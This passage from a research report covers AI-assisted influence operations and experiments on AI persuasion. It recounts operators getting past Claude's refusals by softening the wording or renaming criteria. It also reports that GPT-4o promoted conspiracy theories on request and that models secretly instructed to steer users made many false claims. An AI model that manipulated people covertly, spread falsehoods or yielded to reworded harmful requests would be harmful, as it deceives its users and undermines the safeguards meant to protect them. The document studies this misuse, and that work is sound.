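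Rewording did not hide the network either. On 11 September 2025 its sites, which shared the same hosting, published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, with the tone adjusted for each region. The timing and shared hosting still connected the articles, although proponents of the cheap-text view expect varied wording to make campaigns harder to detect.

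The Malaysian case was more ambitious. Anthropic clearly linked an election-manipulation platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to the platform. The operators used Claude to build software that combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records, so that a client could target each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty. The platform also had about 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, and dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude refused some of the work and identified one dossier as political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and continued.

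On the platform's dashboard, a user could set how many artificial views each politician should receive. One request was for a million views for the sitting prime minister, and the dashboard recorded millions of views for a senior official. These figures came from the seller's software and counted views from the seller's fake accounts, so they could have misled a client about the operation's reach. Anthropic found no evidence that real communities picked up the content, and also rated this operation Category Two.

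In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the capital, Bangui. According to All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The operator supplied topics and talking points, which favoured Russia and the Central African government and attacked France and the opposition. Claude turned them into scripts, posts and briefings that read like the work of a local journalist.

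Claude also did the station's personnel work. It drafted contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia, drafted a system for scoring articles by staff, and recommended which employees to keep and which to dismiss. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

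Anthropic rated this operation Category Four because the station broadcast the material daily and local news outlets carried it. The local outlets are a better reason for the rating than the station. The sponsor founded the station, which makes it part of the operation, so putting propaganda on it is not strictly a breakout. The report contains no listening figures, so the size of the audience is unknown.

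Distribution, rather than better writing, explains why the radio operation reached people and the French one did not. LKM's sites were new, nobody had a reason to visit them, and the accounts that promoted them were fake. Radio Lengo Songo had been on the air for years, and anyone in range could tune in. Wagner had paid to build that audience long before the operators used Claude, which made the station cheaper to run. The operators also got material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training scheme for journalists in exchange for airtime.

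The same report describes four people who used Claude to edit material for Russian state media. Some of that material aired, while one matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views. Across all nine cases, Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material.

### False institutes and planted articles

An influence campaign can try to borrow other people's credibility. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. Its website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published an index of national sovereignty that was favorable to Russia. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the site, mostly in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any sign that a Russian speaker was behind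 the posts.

ChatGPT did not write the institute's articles. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong name. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The operators could have generated as many articles as they wanted for almost nothing, but they stole real ones. They presumably wanted the look of genuine scholarship, and copying costs even less than generating. This case fits poorly with the idea that a shortage of writers was holding manipulation back.

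Typical posts about the institute drew few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported a Russian operation that it rated Category Five, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that a Peruvian outlet reported one such event at a school. After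 a Polish news report about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested that Poland bar entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

This operation reached two continents, but it relied on a fake email and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to make campaign material. Some of the reports falsely took credit for events the operators had nothing to do with, so OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny, warned against taking their claims of impact at face value. Press stories did match the claims in at least the Peruvian case.

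The same group appears to have controlled a fake research centre in Latin America through an invented person. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the group recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These researchers wrote much of what the centre published. The group did use ChatGPT to help forge supposedly leaked documents and script audio recordings. Some of these forgeries circulated online, and a few of the false claims spread far enough that fact-checkers investigated them and officials denied them.

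The Iranian operation reported at the same time is better evidence that AI text can help with distribution. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the war between the US and Iran, and had it draft pitches to editors. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, and that one had almost two million Facebook followers. The follower count doesn't show how many people read the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled a lot more with this a few years ago. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two.

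In this case, the same people using the same model reached a larger audience by getting articles accepted by editors than by posting in bulk. This is not a controlled comparison, but Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. Good English probably mattered more to the editors than it would have to people scrolling past a comment. Easily produced text can therefore gain an operator some distribution, but only where a competent article is all the operator needs to reach an audience.

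The highest ratings have risen over time. None of the first five operations that OpenAI reported in 2024 scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. After those five and before the Peruvian schools case, a Chinese operation reached Category Four by placing long articles critical of the US in Latin American media, though OpenAI thought the operation might have paid for at least some of the space.

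The rise came from contact with real institutions, though it looks a little like the growth that the cheap-text view predicts. Many recent campaigns still rank at the bottom. In one mass-commenting operation, OpenAI found that no comment got more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most got none. In June 2026 it reported on Chinese accounts that posed as Americans opposed to data centres, and found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity.

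The cases developers publish are not a representative sample. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones, which should overstate what operations usually achieve. But some operations might have grown if the company had not banned them, and developers' reports leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. A developer can see an operator's drafts and plans, but not what happens to the text once it is posted elsewhere. Operators also switch models. OpenAI learned from an Anthropic report that an actor it had disrupted in 2024 was behind an operation using Claude the following year.

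Reach is especially hard to judge when an operation works in private. For one campaign that combined public posts with approaches to individuals, OpenAI rated the public part a low Category Two and said it had too little evidence to assess the rest. The companies also have their own interests. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI was not neutral when it reported on foreign accounts criticising data centres, because it was raising money to build them. But OpenAI's report did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving American opposition to the centres.

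### One propaganda site before and after AI

Some of the best evidence comes from outside the developers. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) obtained a nearly complete archive of DC Weekly, a Russian propaganda site that posed as an American news outlet and started using AI partway through its life. (Their paper, published in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, is also called *Generative propaganda*, like the study of influencers and consultants in the previous section.)

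Until 20 September 2023, the site copied its stories almost word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. After then, the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures could often still be traced to another outlet. The operators carelessly left some of the model's notes to them in the published articles. One note stated that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated the article, and others mentioned the slant the operators had asked for.

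The researchers compared articles from before and after the switch, using 22,889 that the site published between April and November 2023. With AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers left the two months before the switch out of this comparison because the site had slowed down then, and including them would have exaggerated the increase.

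The rise in output is a bit odd, since copying and pasting already took almost no effort. One explanation is that the site had been short of stories with the right slant, and a text model let its operators add that slant to ordinary news. DC Weekly did begin to draw on Fox News and on Russian state media, which the model translated. According to the published notes, the model also scored articles for importance, so it probably helped to choose them. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed inside the operation at the same time.

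They also report that the site covered a wider range of subjects. Their software estimated how each article divided among 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of that division, which is higher when an article is spread over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This supports their claim only indirectly and is less convincing than the wider set of sources. The average measures how mixed a typical article was, and a site could cover many subjects in articles that each stuck to one.

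To see whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and wrote down the main claim of each. Respondents who had read an article rated their agreement with its claim and the site's credibility on five-point scales. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement compared with a baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings differed between the periods by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not significant either.

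So the site published more than twice as much with no measurable loss of quality. The AI articles were also compared with human writing, since the older articles were copied from other outlets. But ten articles from each period is a small sample, and participants were given the articles to read, whereas articles on the site might not have found readers.

DC Weekly helped to spread more than a dozen invented stories. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one claiming that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. That reach would put DC Weekly in Category Five at least. Yet the researchers think most of the site's content served mainly to make it look real while the operators planted a few carefully made fakes. The paper doesn't count the site's readers before and after the switch to AI, so it is unclear whether AI brought in a larger audience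 or only added pages that people didn't read.

### What the operators wanted from the models

Much of the work was ordinary drafting. An operator in Kenya had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50 and meant them to look like spontaneous comments from the public. The operator had already chosen the message and hashtags, and used the same template to promote shops. Anthropic rated this campaign Category One. Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public in 2024 that operators were mixing AI text with human writing, and the Burke Institute suggests they still were two years later.

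Translation may be the more valuable use of language models. Three Iranian state-aligned accounts worked in Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and one of the institutions behind them planned for 20 languages. Before text models, that would have taken a staff of translators. A poorly translated article on the Burke Institute's website called a German government the "Svetofor coalition", because the translation kept the Slavic word for "traffic light".

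Influence operations also use models to invent members of the public. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as Chinese immigrants in the US, including students, mothers and clerks, to encourage a YouTuber to criticise the country. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes another Chinese operation, in which ChatGPT wrote hostile comments about a Taiwanese game and then a long article claiming that the game had met with a backlash.

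Operators also used language models for office work, including the contracts in Bangui, the dashboards in Istanbul and the Russians' reports to their bosses. Users of the Iranian accounts that Anthropic identified had Claude write doctrine manuals and plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. The man in Bangladesh wrote a program that requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. He went through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic counted at least 300 false stories from him. As the cheap-text view predicted, one person can now run an operation that used to need a small organisation, though finding viewers is still hard.

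NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) reports on nine ongoing influence operations that Graphika, a company that analyses social media, studied. All of them had increasingly adopted generative AI, but they often used it badly.

Propagandists who use a developer's service also risk detection. Goldstein and colleagues argued that a text model would spare them from hiring freelancers who might become suspicious, but the company hosting the model can become suspicious too, and it has a record of their requests. The Russians who used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors also revealed the operation to OpenAI. Linvill told NPR that they had wanted a shortcut, "but in this case it helped get them caught".

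### Whether anyone has targeted personalities

None of these published cases shows an operation sorting people by personality and sending each type a different message, and none mentions narcissism, psychopathy or any other dark trait as a basis for choosing targets. The operators chose their audiences by country, language, politics, religion or place. The Malaysian platform had millions of voter records, but it targeted constituencies, where personalities vary widely. The Bangladeshi operator took its audience's education into account, wanting stories simple enough for villagers with limited literacy.

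A few cases come closer. Documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose AI propaganda system came to light in August 2025, describe building psychological profiles of individuals. The documents are evidence of what a contractor built or hoped to sell, and the Malaysian dashboard is a reason to be wary of contractors' own accounts. There may soon be more such accounts. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, says that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer these services.

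A Chinese operation that tried to recruit informants in Syria used Claude to look for people who were under financial stress, separated from their families or disillusioned with their cause. Anthropic classes this as surveillance. It is certainly manipulative too, but financial stress and separation from family are circumstances rather than personality traits.

The closest case is an operation that Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its operators collected material from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to compile "psychographic dossiers" on dozens of individuals. Psychographic profiles describe attitudes, interests and sometimes personality, but Anthropic does not specify what these dossiers contained.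 It says only that the operators probably grouped people to tailor messages to them.

The operators also had a way to deliver such messages. They had Claude study roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who as far as Anthropic knows did not know AI was involved. The operation scored only a two on the Breakout Scale because it spread through the group's own media and accounts, but the scale is bad at measuring private conversations. The operators had personal profiles, a trusted name and people who wrote back, which is most of what trait matching requires. There is no published evidence that they tried it, or that the conversations changed anyone's mind.

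## Whether AI-written text persuades, and whether it still persuades when false

Hardly anyone reads what most influence operations write, so the operations never find out whether it persuades. Researchers who pay people to read AI-written text have found that it changes opinions, often by about ten points on a 100-point scale, and that it can lead people into false beliefs about as well as out of them. The effects are much smaller when people are free to ignore the subject.

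### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose a council wants to know whether a chatbot can persuade residents to support a cycle lane. It randomly assigns volunteers to a treatment group, which talks to the chatbot about the cycle lane, or a control group, which talks to it about gardening. The council needs a control group because opinions drift, and some people change their answers just because they were asked twice. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so any later difference in opinion, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the persuasion. If support averages 58 out of 100 in the treatment group and 50 in the control group, the effect is eight points.

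Researchers also use "percentage points" for the share of people who take a side. An eight-point rise in average support could mean that everyone became slightly more supportive of the cycle lane but hardly anyone switched sides. Other studies report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Results in different units can't be compared directly.

Asking people whether a message was persuasive is a poor way to measure its effect, because their ratings rarely correlate with how far it changes minds (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*). Better experiments measure people's opinions directly, then survey the same people again weeks later to see how much of the change has lasted.

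### The largest experiments

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 text models about politics, covering 707 issues in total. Participants rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, which suggests many of them found it interesting.

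Conversations with AI models changed opinions more than written messages did. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about three points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.6 points more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. Smaller studies had found no advantage for conversation. If this larger study is right, results from chatbots overstate what propagandists can achieve with posts and articles, which make up most of their output.

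Larger models persuaded better, but size mattered less than one might expect. A tenfold increase in the computation used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI had changed the later training but doesn't publish the details, so outsiders can't tell which change made the difference.

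The researchers also trained models to persuade. Training them to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations brought no reliable gain. Another method used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations, to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point persuasive effect of open-weight models, but only about 0.6 points to that of the leading commercial models.

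With this help, a small open-weight model from Meta persuaded about as well as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Some models of that size run on a laptop, where the developer can't see how they are used. The method needs tens of thousands of conversations with people who report their opinions before and after, which a covert operator would struggle to collect. But anyone who did collect them could share the trained model.

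### More claims, fewer of them true

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight persuasive strategies. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to persuade. Some strategies that work for human campaigners did worse than the bare instruction, including recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which a campaigner draws out people's own experiences. Information about the individual participant added less than half a point.

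The most persuasive strategies were those that included the most checkable claims in a conversation. On average, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect across all the versions tested. When told to use evidence, the 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other strategies.

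That pattern may not hold for every model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same evidence-heavy instruction to seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that it didn't make them more persuasive overall. It helped Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect on the share of people supporting a position from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers did not produce larger shifts. The experiments covered only two issues, the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants, so they don't overturn a result from 707 issues. But they suggest that citing many facts is one way for a model to persuade, and that some models do better by other means.

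The more persuasive models and strategies also tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web access check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. For the 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 78% of claims accurate under most strategies but 62% when GPT-4o was instructed to use evidence. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.1 points if they initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate.

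The false claims may not be what made the text persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But false claims also added no persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that a model asked for a lot of evidence runs short of good evidence, and that people can't check twenty claims in nine minutes. If so, a campaigner who asks a model for plenty of facts could spread many false claims without asking it to lie.

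### When the conclusion itself is false

Reasonable people can disagree on most of those 707 issues, whereas disinformation often makes false claims. Early research suggested that text models would be good at disinformation. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, showed people tweets written by GPT-3 and by Twitter users. GPT-3's accurate tweets were easier to understand than the human ones, its false tweets were more convincing, and people couldn't tell which tweets GPT-3 had written. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, note that 697 people took part and warn against concluding that AI is more persuasive on every health topic. The experiment tested whether people recognise a falsehood, not whether it changes what they already think.

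*How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* measured agreement, comparing articles by GPT-3 with those by foreign propagandists. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, and when a person improved the prompts or picked out the best results, they could be as persuasive as the propagandists' own. Similarly, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues found no measurable loss of persuasiveness when DC Weekly switched to AI.

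A propagandist might also have a model reword one false message many times, so that it seems to come from many people. Dash, Xu and colleagues tested this in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025), using posts from two real campaigns. One claimed that Donald Trump had won the 2020 US election, and the other that a group of elites was exploiting the coronavirus for profit and power. Some of the 1,200 participants saw many copies of the same post, some saw versions reworded by ChatGPT, and a control group saw other posts.

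Neither the copies nor the rewordings reliably increased belief, by any of three measures. The reworded posts made people think that more of the public agreed with the false story. The effect of the copies on this perception was too uncertain to establish, but in a direct comparison the difference between copies and rewordings was well within what chance would produce. Only the copies made people less willing to share the posts. An unplanned analysis found that the reworded posts raised belief in the exact claims more among Republicans than among Democrats.

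These results give modest support to the fear of Schroeder, Cha and colleagues that swarms of fake accounts can create a false appearance of agreement. Most participants already disbelieved both stories, and repetition works best on claims that people are unsure about, so a campaign might be more effective with a new rumour.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they found neither convincing nor absurd, then had a model argue for or against it. A check classified 91% of the theories as false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief started at about 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by a similar 12.1 points when the model argued against it. Ordinary GPT-4o had nearly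 the same effects and complied with the request to promote the theory 97% of the time.

People also liked the misleading chatbot better, rating its arguments as stronger and its manner as more cooperative. Their trust in AI rose more than it did among those who heard the case against. This may be because the chatbot agreed with a suspicion they already half held.

Accurate arguments still had two advantages. Arguing against a conspiracy theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved 7% that far. Arguing against a theory also had far more influence on what people said they would post. In the last experiment, the share who said they would publicly post in favour of their conspiracy theory fell by 24 percentage points after a model argued against it, while no model's arguments in favour raised that share by more than nine points. People may be more careful about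 what they say in public than about what they privately believe, which would hinder a campaign that relies on them to spread its story.

Telling the model to use only accurate information reduced its effect when promoting a conspiracy theory to 4.6 points, but hardly changed its effect when arguing against one. Some of the drop came from conversations in which the model refused to promote the theory or ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. But even when it did promote the theory, it had only 64% of the effect of ordinary GPT-4o. Its remaining effect came from arranging true statements misleadingly. For example, a chatbot could suggest that a council removed a bench to please a café owner by mentioning that the café opened the same week and that its owner knows a councillor. Both facts might be true, and a fact-checker checking each one separately would find nothing wrong.

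False statements seem to make AI-written text more persuasive when the conclusion is false, although they added little in the political conversations. There is plenty of true evidence on both sides of a minimum wage debate, but not for a faked moon landing. Still, models with a higher share of false claims were not necessarily more persuasive. When Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories, 41% of its claims were false and belief rose by 23 points. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so, 89% of its claims were false and belief rose by 16 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.

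Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. But this correction came immediately after the first conversation and began by telling people that the chatbot had misled them. Outside an experiment, people who read propaganda seldom get such a correction. The experiments also involved only people who were undecided, so they don't show that a chatbot can convince a firm sceptic.

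### From opinions to choices

Changing people's stated opinions is of little use to a manipulator unless their behaviour changes too. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) comes closer to testing whether it does. Its 233 participants asked an adviser based on GPT-4o about an imaginary purchase or an emotional problem. Each scenario had one good option and three worse ones. For example, one of the bad options for someone buying a fitness tracker was a cheap device whose subscription would eventually take the buyer over budget. Some participants had a neutral adviser, and others had one secretly instructed to steer them towards a particular bad option.

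The odds that someone rated the bad option above the best one were 5.2 times as high with the manipulative adviser as with the neutral one for purchases, and 5.5 times as high for emotional problems. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so odds five times as high don't mean that people were five times as likely to do this. If 30% of people with a neutral adviser preferred the bad option (an invented figure), their odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 5.2 gives odds of 2.2, or 69% of people, which would still be a very large effect.

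Another version of the adviser also had a catalogue of psychological tactics. The corresponding ratios were 8.0 and 5.7, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the tactics helped overall. Would-be manipulators may therefore need very little expertise. Every adviser, including the neutral one, had the participant's personality scores, so the experiment can't show whether the scores made any difference. Rating a fitness tracker also costs nothing, and the products were imaginary and unbranded, so there were no reviews to look up.

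In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a free e-book through either a search engine or a chatbot, and secretly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbots nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. Choosing a free book is a low-stakes decision, but participants did receive the book they chose.

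The strategies that best change political opinions seem to differ from those that best prompt political action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, for causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Supplying facts improved people's opinions of the petitions more than any other strategy, but increased signatures the least. Among the versions tested, those that changed opinions most were no better at getting people to sign, though with only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, the study could have missed a moderate link.

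The effects on signing were mostly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among those who didn't. An influence operation might therefore get sympathisers to act even if it converts no one. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, and treated this as a reason for calm, but it is less reassuring if those people are the easiest to mobilise.

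### What it costs to persuade one person

The cost of persuading one person is the cost per contact divided by the fraction of contacts that persuade someone. If a leaflet costs 50 cents and persuades one reader in 200, persuading one reader costs $100.

Chen and colleagues used this formula to compare chatbots with campaign videos. In their first experiment, both immediately raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, the increase was about five points. They used the five-point figure, then worked out the cost of finding an audience.

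| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video adverts on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, with paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the chatbots' cost in the published version as $48 to $75 per person persuaded. The comparison that makes chatbots look cheaper than adverts assumes that adverts lose 99% of their effect outside the laboratory and that chatbots lose none. Chen and colleagues asked twelve experts how much of the adverts' effect would survive in real life, and used the lowest answer, 1%. The highest answer was 60% and the median was 14%. At the median, adverts would cost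 about $7 per person persuaded, far less than any of the chatbots.

The assumption about chatbots matters just as much. To stay below $100, the cheapest method would have to keep at least 48% of its laboratory effect and the most expensive at least 74%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated what chatbots can do, since their paid participants seemed more willing to engage than people who arrived through Meta's adverts. But models have improved, and Chen, Kalla and Le found that newer ones immediately raised support on the same issue by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per person would fall by about a third. The videos lasted no more than a minute, though, and a typical chatbot wrote over 600 words, so part of the chatbots' advantage may come from people spending longer with them.

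Traditional campaigns may also be easier to expand, because advertisers can buy more views but can't make people accept an invitation to chat. This depends on adverts working better than the $100 estimate assumes. Of 8,253 people who saw one of the Meta adverts, only 73 wrote at least two messages in a conversation. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing that advert to 130 million Americans would persuade 57,000. The pool of paid participants is much smaller, at about 110,000 people, of whom 5,500 would change their minds. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million viewers, and would persuade 21,000 of them under the researchers' harsh assumption about adverts or 294,000 under the experts' median estimate.

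Running the model cost about five cents per conversation, out of a total of $3.68. Generating the text for free would therefore have cut the cost of persuading someone this way by little more than 1%. The rest was spent on getting people to talk, as one would expect on the limited-reach view. Posting to strangers from fake accounts costs very little, but those posts get much less of each person's attention.

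### What survives outside the survey

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), an experiment in which 3,160 American voters did everyday tasks with a chatbot that the researchers had built. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot throughout, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same subject.

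Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. The open conversation shifted voting intentions on a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while the hidden campaign shifted them by one point, too little to distinguish from zero.

Much of the problem was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to steer people towards economics. People rarely discuss politics with chatbots in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, were about elections or voting.

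Velez and colleagues estimated that the people who did encounter the argument did not move much either, by only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical hidden mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing also explains some of the gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while the effects of most hidden mentions had days or weeks to fade. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, still well under half the effect of the open conversation.

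Some conditions of this test favoured hidden persuasion, because few Americans have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. Others made persuasion harder, since the instructions called for restraint and participants knew they might meet persuasive material. A less subtle company would probably change more minds, but its users would be more likely to notice. Even the restrained version led people to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

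Knowing that a machine wrote a text seems to make no difference to how persuasive it is. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that identified itself as an AI persuaded people as well as one that claimed to be human. But Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Suspicion of the chatbot's purpose may matter more than knowing what it is. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning shown before the conversation gave people some protection. In one of its experiments, some participants were also told what the chatbot was trying to achieve, which an influence operation tries to hide.

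## Whether matching a message to personality makes it more persuasive

AI-generated text can shift opinions even when the model has no information about the reader, so matching a message to the reader's personality is useful to a campaigner only if it shifts opinions further. Experiments on this conflict less than their headlines suggest. People often prefer a message matched to their personality to a mismatched one, but a matched message is usually little more persuasive than a good message written for everyone, and it is sometimes less persuasive.

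Most research on matching uses the Big Five, the standard set of broad personality traits: openness to experience (roughly, curiosity and a taste for the new), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low). Other experiments tailor messages to demographic details such as age, sex and party, which real campaigns are more likely to have than personality data.

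### Guessing the trait and writing to suit it

Trait matching takes two steps, profiling people and writing to suit them. Software could do much of the profiling before good text models existed, as Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) explain in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. Researchers trained programs on data from people who had filled in a personality questionnaire, and the programs could then estimate traits from Facebook likes, posts, profile pictures, card spending and phone sensors. According to an estimate cited in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 300 likes are enough for a program to predict someone's personality better than their spouse can, though this leaves open how accurate spouses are.

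The second step still needed writers. A shop with ten products that wanted versions for the high and low ends of four traits would have had to commission 80 adverts. Text models made this step cheap, apparently without making the adverts worse. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 400 people adverts written for open or neurotic readers, some by a model and some by human experts. People with the matching personality chose the model's adverts 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie.

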